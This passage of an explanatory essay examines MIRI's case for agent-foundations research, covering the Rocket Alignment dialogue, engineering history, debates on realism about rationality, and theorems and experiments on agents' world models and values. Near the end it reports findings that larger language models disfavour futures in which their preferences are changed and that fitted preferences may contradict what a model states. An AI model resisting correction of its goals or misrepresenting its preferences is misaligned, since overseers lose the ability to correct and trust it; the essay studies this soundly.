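- $I$: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align general AI.
- $F$: people can find a precise theory of rationality.
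- $U$: people can use that theory to help align general AI.
- $A$: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent.

If somebody accepts $M$, the formula is false whatever they think about theories of rationality. Suppose instead that they reject $M$ and accept $S$. If they also accept $I$, the formula is true whatever the other variables are. If they reject $I$ and think that a precise theory exists but would be useless in practice, the formula's truth depends on $A$.

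The foundations-first claim requires every alternative to fail, including limited AI. This is stronger than $\lnot M$, the premise that machine learning safety is unpromising. If nothing else can work, people need the theory even if they will never find it, so the statements in the large brackets don't affect whether it is necessary. They matter only for deciding whether the research is worth doing. MIRI could therefore become pessimistic about getting significant results in time, as it later did, and still believe the theory was needed.

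So the argument depends mostly on the alternatives failing, and MIRI never made a clear public case that they would. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an introduction for newcomers to alignment, describes people who look for an explanation of why these questions are unavoidable and find only "bits and pieces". Dewey had the same trouble after many conversations with MIRI. Christiano gave his own approach roughly even odds of working, and understood MIRI's answer to whether it would work to be "obviously not". As he described it, MIRI believed it had basically ruled out the easy approaches, but for complicated and subtle reasons. Bensinger thought this was mostly right, except that Soares considered those approaches harder than what MIRI was trying to do.

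## Does the comparison with rocketry support the argument?

MIRI found its reasons hard to explain, and one of its best-known attempts was a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote and MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world where people have learned to build aeroplanes and basic rockets by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws.

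Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which has the same initials as the real MIRI. Alfonso has read in the news that "spaceplanes" might attack cities or be possessed by evil spirits, and he assumes her institute works on these dangers. Beth says the problem is more basic. If somebody launches a rocket pointed at the Moon, it will probably not get there, and nobody knows where to point it instead.

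Alfonso suggests that the pilot could steer back whenever the rocket drifts off course, that engineers could design better fins, or that astronomers could study the Moon's surface for landmarks. He is baffled that Beth's colleagues spend their time on cannonballs, since everyone knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. Beth replies that they know this too. They study cannons because people have had mathematics for aiming them since the sixteenth century, and because anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy. She is worried that her institute can't solve it.

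Most parts of the story have a counterpart in MIRI's research:

| In the dialogue | In AI research |
|---|---|
| Getting a rocket into space | Building a highly capable AI |
| Landing it softly on the Moon | Making the AI pursue what its operators intend |
| Choosing a crater to land in | Choosing the AI's goals |
| A cannonball that circles the Earth forever ("tiling positions") | An agent that can trust its successors |
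| Working out positions from changing accelerations ("logical undiscreteness") | Logical uncertainty |
| Steering fins | Correcting an AI while it is in use |
| "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel" | "Good old-fashioned AI", the logic-based programs of earlier decades |

The cannonball is partly a pun on tiling agents. Repetition is central to the AI problem because an agent's goals have to survive one replacement after another. Rocket engineers, however, mainly need to understand curved paths, and a repeating orbit is only a convenient example of one.

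The dialogue calls the lack of calculus "logical undiscreteness". Suppose somebody wants to know how far a dropped stone falls in the first second if it speeds up by 9.81 metres per second every second. Without calculus, they could divide the second into ten steps, pretend that the stone keeps the speed it has at the start of each step until the next one, and add up the distances. This gives 4.41 metres. A hundred steps give 4.86 metres and a thousand give 4.90. Calculus gives the exact limit, 4.905 metres, and also works when the acceleration keeps changing, as a rocket's does.

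Nate Soares had earlier turned a draft of the dialogue into an essay, MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015). He wrote that people often asked what would go wrong with a rocket if nobody developed calculus, as though the pilot might fail to add up small course changes fast enough. He answered that people whose tools assume straight paths need calculus to discuss curved ones at all. He argued that people likewise need a theory of logical uncertainty to describe any AI they could really build.

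### A cannonball in orbit

Beth wants to know how fast an ideal cannon must fire a ball horizontally for the ball never to land, if the Earth is perfectly round and has no air. With Newton's physics, the answer takes a few lines. In a short time $t$, a ball with speed $v$ travels a distance $vt$ and falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Over the same distance, the curve of the Earth takes the ground down by about $(vt)^2/2R$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius. The ball stays at the same height if the two drops are equal:

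$$\frac{gt^2}{2} = \frac{(vt)^2}{2R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \sqrt{gR} = \sqrt{9.81 \times 6{,}371{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second}$$

At 7.9 kilometres per second, the ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second, and the ground curves away beneath it by the same distance. The ball returns to the cannon after about 84 minutes.

This answer is useful beyond cannons because real satellites just above the atmosphere travel at nearly the same speed. The calculation also shows that the speed has to be sideways. An engineer who thought that staying in space only required getting high enough would build a rocket that went straight up and fell back down.

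### Why aiming ahead of the Moon fails

Alfonso first wants to point the rocket's nose at the Moon. The rocket would miss, because the Moon travels at about 1.02 kilometres per second and would move some 265,000 kilometres, or 76 times its own diameter, during a three-day flight.

He then proposes aiming at where the Moon will be, as a hunter aims ahead of a flying duck. Beth says her colleagues considered this very early and are fairly sure it still fails, but she can't show him why without a theory of gravity. To aim ahead of a moving target, he has to know how long the shot will take, and the Earth's gravity greatly changes that time.

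Suppose the rocket shuts off its engine 185 kilometres above the Earth at a speed of 10.96 kilometres per second. If it kept that speed in a straight line, it would cover the 384,400 kilometres to the Moon's orbit in 9.7 hours. The Moon would move 36,000 kilometres in that time, so Alfonso would aim 36,000 kilometres ahead. But the Earth pulls the rocket back all the way. Counting only the Earth's gravity, its speed $v$ at distance $r$ from the Earth's centre is given by

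$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2GM\left(\frac{1}{r_0} - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

where $v_0$ and $r_0$ are the starting speed and distance, $M$ is the Earth's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. By the time the rocket reaches the Moon's distance, it is moving at less than 1 kilometre per second, and the trip has taken about three days. The Moon is then some 229,000 kilometres beyond the point Alfonso chose. Gravity also bends the rocket's path, which makes his aim worse still.

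Small errors in speed matter more than he could guess. If the rocket started 1% slower, it would get only about halfway before falling back to Earth.

### Beth's claims

Beth makes several independent claims. One is that people can learn from idealised problems, and the cannonball example supports it. But Yudkowsky chose that example knowing what Newton had done with it. Beth can only pick a problem that confuses her and looks solvable, and hope that the answer turns out to matter. Soares made the same admission in the 2015 essay. Without hindsight, early rocket theorists might have studied Aristotle's physics or the aether instead of gravitation.

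An idealised problem is most useful if people can add back later what it leaves out. Beth can ignore the air because a rocket leaves most of the atmosphere within minutes, and engineers can deal with those minutes separately. AIXI suited MIRI's purposes less well, because it placed the agent outside its world and so removed the problems that MIRI most wanted to understand. MIRI's own work often gives agents unlimited time to search for proofs, and nobody knows whether researchers can add time limits back later or whether leaving them out also removes the problems MIRI wants to understand.

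Beth also claims that vague plans almost never work. She would give a plan that merely sounds plausible about a 0% chance of reaching the Moon, and a plan that seems certain to work in principle perhaps an 85% chance under the best conditions. Part of her reason is that when she points out a flaw to people with an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders, they reply that their rocket won't do that. Since they never specify exactly what the rocket will do, nobody can show that the plan fails, and nobody learns anything from the argument.

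That is a good rule for a research discussion. As a forecast, it depends on how small the target is. Seen from the Earth, the Moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky:

$$\frac{\pi \times 1737^2}{4\pi \times 384{,}400^2} \approx \frac{1}{196{,}000}$$

A rocket launched in a random direction would therefore almost certainly miss, even without the complications of gravity. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Such a figure would have to cover the systems that people might actually train, which are far from a random selection because developers keep adjusting them towards the behaviour they want. If a large share of those systems were safe, somebody with only a rough idea of what they were doing might well build a safe one.

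Beth's remaining worry is that the pilot may be unable to correct the course later. She doesn't know that steering fins work by deflecting air and so do nothing in space, but she suspects they may stop working high up. She thinks a rocket could still make small corrections to a good course but couldn't turn around from a bad one as an aeroplane can.

She is right about real spacecraft, which steer with small engines and little fuel. If a spacecraft is going to miss its target by 10,000 kilometres and has 60 hours of flight left, a sideways push of 46 metres per second corrects the error, if we ignore gravity. With six hours left, the push has to be ten times as strong. In 1965 a course correction failed on the Soviet probe Luna 6, which then missed the Moon by 160,000 kilometres, even though its operators understood gravity.

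The fins are the most useful part of the comparison for MIRI. People can retrain a weak AI or switch it off, but these methods may work only because the AI is weak, just as fins work only because there is air. Someone who understands why a safeguard works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. But engineers who understand how fins work can know that fins need air without having a theory of how the planets move.

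### What engineers knew when they built things

Yudkowsky's world is invented, so the history of real machines is a better test of whether theory has to come first.

Engineers made working steam engines without a theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and people built hundreds more that century, mostly to pump water out of mines. James Watt later roughly doubled the engine's fuel efficiency. Sadi Carnot did not publish the theory until 1824.

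High-pressure steam engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, but their boilers kept exploding. By 1838, steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a history of the steamboat law that Congress passed that year. By then the government had paid the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia to investigate the explosions, the first technical inquiry of this kind it had funded.

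In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson uses the boilers to argue that technology often gets ahead of the science behind it, and that accidents increase until the science catches up. Engineers had quickly learned much about thermodynamics, the strength of materials and the action of steam in the cylinder. But they knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion affected it, so the safety devices they added didn't work. Accident rates fell rapidly only after the middle of the century, when engineers understood how boilers generate steam.

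The boiler case is the best historical evidence for MIRI's side, because people tried to fix the problem without understanding it and failed. But the knowledge they lacked was specific to boilers, and engineers gained it after decades of building them. The case supports Daniel Dewey's view that people need some good account of what a dangerous machine is doing. It gives less support to the idea that they need a general theory before they build the machine.

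The Wright brothers started with a theory and found that its numbers were wrong. They calculated a glider's lift by multiplying the wing area, the square of the airspeed, a lift coefficient for the wing, and a constant called the Smeaton coefficient. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted. The accepted Smeaton coefficient was 0.005, but they calculated from their own data that it should be about 0.0033. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326.

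That correction cuts the predicted lift by only a third, so something else had to be wrong. The brothers suspected the lift coefficients, which came from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. They built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 model surfaces in about two months. They concluded that Lilienthal's data were right for his wing shape, but that lift varied greatly with shape. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. They never derived the lift of a wing from the laws of physics, but the equation helped them see which numbers to check.

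In the same year, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass with its fuel, and $m_1$ is its mass once the fuel is gone. The logarithm appears because a rocket has to accelerate the fuel it hasn't burned yet. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) gives performance figures for the F-1, the first-stage engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket, that imply an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second at high altitude. A single-stage rocket with that exhaust speed would need an $m_0/m_1$ of about 14 to reach 7.9 kilometres per second. About 93% of its initial mass would be fuel and oxygen, even without allowing for air resistance or the climb against gravity.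 Engineers therefore build rockets in stages that drop away when empty.

Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation is a real case of theory before engineering, since Robert Goddard didn't launch the first liquid-fuelled rocket until 1926. Engineers also learned something from the equation they would otherwise have learned slowly and at great expense.

But this equation and Newton's laws of motion were not enough to prevent combustion instability, which could destroy the F-1 engine. Pressure waves inside an engine disturb the burning, and the burning strengthens the waves. Between January 1959 and May 1960, engineers ran 44 early tests of full-scale injectors, the parts that spray fuel and oxygen into the chamber. In 20 of these tests, the pressure began to swing by more than the chamber's average pressure, and the face of the injector burned each time.

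NASA's contractors spent the next few years trying designs. Oefelein and Yang count about 3,200 full-scale tests over the engine's development, about 2,000 of them in Project First, a programme that ran from October 1962 to September 1966 to cure the instability. The engineers tried 14 injection patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, the metal dividers that stick out from the injector and damp the waves. They also set off small bombs inside the running engine to start the instability, and kept the designs in which it died away. NASA reports that 65 F-1 engines lifted 13 Saturn Vs from 1967 to 1973 without combustion instability.

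The engineers filmed combustion through the transparent walls of a smaller chamber, and they knew in general terms that they had to damp the waves or weaken the link between the waves and the burning. But Oefelein and Yang wrote in 1993 that full-scale test data were still the most reliable guide for designers. Astronauts had flown on engines whose burning nobody could calculate from first principles. This is hard to reconcile with Beth's claim that a design needs a rigorous argument to have any real chance, unless her claim is only about aiming the rocket.

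Testing succeeded here under favourable conditions. When an engine was unstable, the instability was obvious at once. Engineers could provoke it at will, and a ruined engine cost money but did no wider damage. Making AI safe in the same way requires failures that are just as visible and do as little damage.

Aiming also took practice after the theory was complete. The first six flights in NASA's Ranger programme to photograph the Moon all failed. Ranger 3 missed the Moon by about 37,000 kilometres in January 1962 after a series of malfunctions, and the programme first succeeded with Ranger 7 in July 1964. Beth could accept this, since she claims only that theory raises the chance of success above zero. NASA also didn't need the best available theory of gravity. Soares wrote in his essay that nobody should halt a space programme to wait for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics.

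### A short theory that people could check

Readers of the dialogue know that Beth is looking for something real, because they know Newton's law of gravitation, which fits on one line and covers the cannonball, the rocket and the Moon. This is largely why Alfonso seems foolish for doubting her. Nobody has found a comparable law for agency, and there may not be one as short.

A critic in the discussion of the MIRI essay compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers trying to make the Saturn V safe from what they knew about fire arrows. The reply was that MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians of that time studying calculus and gravity, which would have been hard but much easier than safety engineering for a rocket nobody had imagined. This is a good reply if agency has an equivalent of calculus, but the rocket comparison can't establish that it does, because Yudkowsky and Soares both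 include calculus in the example from the start.

Newton could also check his theory of gravity against the Moon, nearly three centuries before anyone travelled into space. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at $9.81/60^2 = 0.0027$ metres per second squared. Its actual acceleration, calculated from its speed and distance as $v^2/r$, is also 0.0027. Researchers who want a theory of superhuman agents have no such agents to observe, so in this respect the comparison makes MIRI's task look easier than it is.

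The same critic objected that people never flew to the Moon, or even made rockets into effective weapons, until they had calculus and celestial mechanics. The knowledge needed to aim a rocket arrived together with the knowledge needed to build a powerful one. Soares had conceded that building a working rocket without calculus would be enormously difficult, though he thought a determined civilisation might manage it. But AI development has turned out to be closer to the world Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine than to the real history of rocketry, because AI companies have built very capable systems without a theory of agency.

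### Failed launches and second chances

Beth says the aiming problem is urgent because it will take the longest to solve, but she never says why anyone has to solve it before launching. Alfonso could fire a rocket, see how far it missed, and adjust the next one, and after enough launches he might have a table of directions and speeds that worked. The foundations-first claim needs a reason why he can't do this. In the argument Dewey set out, the reason was that a misaligned superhuman agent might do catastrophic harm and leave nobody able to intervene. The dialogue has no equivalent, since a rocket that misses the Moon drifts off into space.

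Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he wanted to explain what kind of research MIRI did, and that he had argued elsewhere that people would get only one attempt. Several readers said the dialogue helped them understand the research. They had assumed that MIRI expected future systems to fail because of some puzzle in decision theory, and they now saw the puzzles as signs of missing concepts. This is a fair defence of the dialogue as an explanation, but it means that the case for developing theory first has to rest on other arguments.

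After SpaceX's Starship exploded on its first test flight in April 2023, Yudkowsky added the missing premise to the comparison by arguing that aligning a superhuman AI would be like landing such a rocket safely on the first attempt. Critics answered that SpaceX had chosen to test early because losing a rocket with nobody on board was cheaper than doing more analysis. The explosion therefore showed very little about whether the company could have succeeded the first time if it had needed to. One critic thought the useful question was how much more a first-time success would cost. An extra 10% would be manageable, but a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem, because no company would pay it while its competitors did not.

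The critic also pointed out that having only one chance at the real thing doesn't rule out experimenting beforehand. NASA landed people on the Moon at its first attempt, in July 1969, after years of engine tests, robotic landings and crewed flights around the Moon. These rehearsals were informative because engines and spacecraft obey the same physical laws in a test as on a mission. Facts about rockets can't establish whether an AI would behave the same way after testing as during it.

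The dialogue shows how people can learn about Moon flights from a cannon that no one will ever fire, which is a good reason to take MIRI's idealised problems seriously. But it gives no reason to think that a comparable theory of agency exists, or that people must have it before they build agents.

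## Is agency simple enough to have a precise theory?

In its comparison with rocketry, MIRI assumes that agency, like motion, has discoverable exact laws. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named this belief "realism about rationality" and explained why he doubted it.

He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, so anyone who can measure both can calculate it exactly. An organism's fitness is, roughly, how well it can expect to pass on its genes. Biology makes little sense without the idea, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, all its genes and everything around it. For example, a thick coat makes a fox fitter in the Arctic but less fit in the Sahara.

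Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks all look messy. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he wouldn't count physics as a simple theory of biology. He granted that people do well at many things evolution never prepared them for, which suggests they have some general ability. But animals can also thrive in places where their ancestors never lived, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to define precisely.

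Ngo's essay grew out of an argument with a friend about morality. Ngo thought people could live with some contradictions in their moral preferences, much as they live with odd tastes in food. The friend said this was like accepting that 51 is prime, and that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he became vastly more intelligent. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular", as people are. Researchers can partly test this disagreement by checking whether contradictions become rarer as a system becomes more capable.

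### Would a theory like evolution be enough?

Abram Demski of MIRI replied that he too thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum. Rice and Manheim quote him as saying that he doesn't think there is "a true rationality out there in the world". But he didn't think this counted against the research. He argued that a biologist before Darwin who noticed how much different animals have in common should have wanted a theory to explain it, even though fitness would turn out to be messy, and he wanted a similar theory for agents.

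The theory of evolution is a better precedent for MIRI than fitness alone suggests, because parts of it are exact. One example that came up in the discussion is the Price equation. If offspring have the same trait as their parents, it states that the average value of a trait $z$ changes in one generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ is the number of offspring an individual leaves, $\bar w$ is the average of $w$, and the covariance measures how far $w$ and $z$ rise together. Suppose half of a population of beetles is brown and half is green. Each brown beetle leaves three offspring and each green one leaves one. With $z = 1$ for brown and 0 for green, the covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the brown share rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. The equation is exact, but somebody has to count the offspring. It offers no way to work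 out from a beetle's body that brown ones will leave three.

Decision theory has a similar form. Given an agent's probabilities and the values it places on outcomes, expected utility theory determines its best action. It doesn't explain where the probabilities and values come from, and for a trained network nobody wrote them down. Rohin Shah, a critic of the agenda, accepted that a theory with complicated inputs can still be precise if people can estimate those inputs well. Finding out whether anybody can do this for a trained agent will take mathematics and experiments.

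### How much can an imprecise theory support?

Shah's objection came from how people build complicated things. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about how the processor adds. Engineers built search engines on many such layers, and it would be very hard to explain a search engine only in terms of logic gates. Layering works because each layer does almost exactly what the layer above requires. If each layer worked only 90% of the time, independently of the others, a single layer might still be useful, but ten layers would all work at once only about 35% of the time.

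An imprecise theory can still support conclusions that lie close to it. For example, somebody who understands natural selection can infer that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah expected a theory of rationality to support only inferences of this kind, so he doubted that it would affect real machine learning systems. Rice and Manheim used his point to define a precise theory as one that supports two or more levels of abstraction, and an imprecise theory as one that supports at most one. Their example of a precise theory is economics, to the extent that economists have managed to reason from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions.

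Demski answered that biologists did build on fitness, for instance in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski also argued that people can become confident in a system without predicting everything about it. Computer security experts don't usually have exact models of attackers; they look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. This is a serious difficulty for trained networks. A theorem that an agent with a certain goal would never want to change that goal is of little use until somebody can show that a particular network has it.

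Paul Christiano saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy", in the words of Jessica Taylor's 2017 summary of his views. He also thought it confusing to treat conscious deliberation as the foundation of the mind, because the reflexes that drive behaviour both produce deliberation and respond to it. If he is right, a theory of ideal deliberation would leave out most of what determines how people act.

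However, messy details don't always rule out a precise theory. John Wentworth, who hopes for a theory that covers every agent, compares it to statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles. Nobody can follow every molecule in a litre of air, but a simple law still describes its pressure. That law works because differences between molecules average out. Nobody has shown that the details of a mind do the same, and one false belief about which switch controls the brakes can change what an agent does next.

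### Does perfect intelligence exist?

During the exchange, Ngo decided that he had confused two questions. One is whether the best description of how intelligence works will turn out to be lawlike. The other is whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, so that there is such a thing as perfect rationality. By 2020 he thought the real disagreement was about how much people could learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the systems they were worried about.

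Ngo wanted researchers to begin with intelligence as it works in real cases. People who studied electricity in this way found laws connecting voltage, current and resistance before they knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Extreme cases are sometimes informative, as when Einstein learned a great deal by imagining ever greater speeds. But it is hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be. It might live forever or have endless offspring, and Ngo doubted that thinking about such creatures would have led anybody to the theory of evolution.

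Demski partly agreed, and he had already begun to question the emphasis on perfect rationality in his own work. But he said MIRI had inherited that ideal from older decision theory and was trying to fit it into the physical world. Logical induction, for example, was meant to describe a reasoner that has limited computing power and keeps improving. He conceded that it still needs a massive amount of computation, and that reflective oracles need an infinite amount. Ngo replied that if the ideal is incoherent, trying to fit it into the physical world probably won't achieve much.

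Logical induction gives each of them some support. Its single criterion implies many desirable properties, as one would hope in a subject that has laws. But the criterion constrains early beliefs so little that it doesn't single out one perfect reasoner.

In a later comment on his essay, Ngo wrote that his position had shifted dramatically over several years and that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised, though he hadn't reread the essay to see how close. He thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also endorsed another commenter's description of a rich field of study that includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution, Wittgenstein on language and Hegel on development, and said he would add game theory as a central example. A field this broad may not produce an equation as simple as the one for momentum.

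### What a capable agent must know

The people in this debate mostly argued from analogy. More recently, researchers have proved theorems about what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, regardless of its architecture or training.

The theorems concern world models, which in this setting are estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. Some AI systems plan with an explicit model, while others learn only which actions tend to work. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of long-term goals has learned a world model, even if nobody gave it one.

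The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing any one of several such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find out whether the agent knows this. The observer asks the agent to press a red or blue button and then pull the lever ten times. The agent succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most $r$ times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than $r$ times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its best option is to press the button for the likelier result.

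| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red when $r$ reaches 7, which shows the observer that the door opens about seven times in ten. More pulls give a finer estimate. By doing the same for every state and action, the observer can reconstruct the agent's whole model from its choices, without looking inside it. If the true probability is $P$ and the estimate is $\hat P$, Richens and colleagues prove that

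$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a probability of 50% and the agent always performs optimally, goals of depth 51 are enough to estimate that probability to within 10 percentage points, and goals of depth 5,001 to within 1 point. If the agent's failure rate is one half, the error at depth 51 can be 14 points.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.6 percentage points, which is six times the event's true probability. An agent could meet every condition of the theorem and still assign the event zero probability. People checking an agent's reliability would often care most about rare accidents.

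An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it chooses perfectly.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the agent being competent at everything, at least in worlds this simple.

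The other assumptions are harder to relax. The probabilities must never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The second condition excludes every irreversible accident, including the agent's own destruction. The agent also acts on its world from outside, as AIXI does, so the theorem doesn't cover the problems of embedded agents.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world. For these agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

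The extension has the odd consequence that an agent must know the probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the real state of the world and set no deadline, so the agent needs knowledge only for its opening bet and can then move at random until the required events have happened. The result might fail if the agent had to act quickly, and it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. The theorem therefore applies to agents that are good at a rather special kind of bet, while most practical tasks have deadlines.

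### Knowing what causes what

An agent may also have to cope with changes to the world. Suppose an agent looks at a barometer each morning to decide whether to take an umbrella. It should ignore the reading if it learns that somebody has glued the needle to "rain", but keep using it if it learns that the climate has become wetter. To get both cases right, it has to know that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. It can't learn this from records of how often rain and low readings coincide alone.

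Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent makes nearly the best decision after every change in a certain broad class, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the best possible. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which some cause never affects the average result.

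Richens and Everitt assume that somebody tells the agent what has changed. An agent that had to find this out for itself would need at least as much knowledge. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of carrying an umbrella but not of most things that people want agents to do. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The 2026 paper itself considers an agent that isn't told its task or its surroundings and has only its own experience to go on, so whatever model it has must be in its memory.

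These theorems are some of the best evidence for realism about rationality. They assume only competence, yet reach an exact conclusion about systems that nobody designed to have a world model. The often-quoted 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system is much weaker, because even a machine that always did the same thing could count as a model. But knowledge of the world is only one of the two inputs decision theory needs.

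### Do language models have consistent values?

The other input is what the agent values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether the preferences of large language models fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

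Since the answers varied, they repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome. They then looked for an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each outcome that would reproduce these choices. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $d$ be the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

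The model should then prefer $x$ as often as a standard normal variable falls below $d$. If $x$ has an average utility of 1, $y$ has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of one half, then $d$ is 1 and the model should prefer $x$ 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted the formula better and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the rate in the largest models fell below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes. They valued an intermediate outcome more if it was likely to lead to something good, and this pattern disappeared when the experimenters made the probabilities unrealistic.

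So far, Ngo's friend seems to have been right that contradictions become rarer as systems become more capable, but one result points the other way. When Mazeika and colleagues offered the models $1,000 now or a different sum later, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by $1 + 0.1t$ if it has to wait $t$ months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in five months, which it values at $867. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at $455 and $481 and prefers the $1,300. Once the year has passed, it prefers the $1,000 again. An ideal agent with fixed goals would discount by the same proportion each month and never reverse its choice like this.

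Consistent answers are also weaker evidence of values than they may seem. A program that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sounded would never produce a cycle of preferences. The results on gambles and stepping stones make this explanation less likely, but every model in the study learned from human writing and may have absorbed consistent opinions from it without having goals of its own. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models have increasingly similar utilities because their training data overlaps.

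The way they asked the questions also matters, because a model couldn't answer that it had no preference. If it chose "A" whichever outcome came first, averaging over both orders would record it as indifferent. This averaging is a sensible way to remove the effect of order, but it also hides inconsistency, since an agent with stable preferences wouldn't care which option came first. Richens and colleagues note that current agents don't obey the axioms of rational choice, so they avoided assuming that agents do.

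The most useful test for predicting behaviour let the models answer freely, with questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is real predictive success, but it leaves almost four in ten choices unexplained, and the models were only describing what they would do. Fitted utilities can also conflict with direct answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

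The experiment did find one tendency that theorists had expected. An agent with goals has a reason to keep them, because a future self with other goals would pursue something else. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes. A general idea about agents thus predicted the direction of an effect, which is about what Shah would expect from an imprecise theory.

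### From describing an agent to predicting it

To predict what an agent will do, an observer needs to know both its goals and its beliefs about the world. The observer can then work out the best plan and expect the agent to follow something like it. Researchers who know an agent's model of the world can also try to infer its goals from its behaviour. If they know its goals instead, they can use the theorem of Richens and colleagues to infer the model from its behaviour. But with a newly trained agent, they may have only its behaviour to start from.

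The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it is given, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. The same model of the world would serve an agent that wanted to cure a disease and one that wanted to spread it, so the theorem doesn't help us tell them apart.

Even with known goals, watching an agent may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It always picks the one it expects to do the most good, and it has learned exactly how each works on ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything that anyone has observed:

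| Patients | First treatment succeeds | Second treatment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
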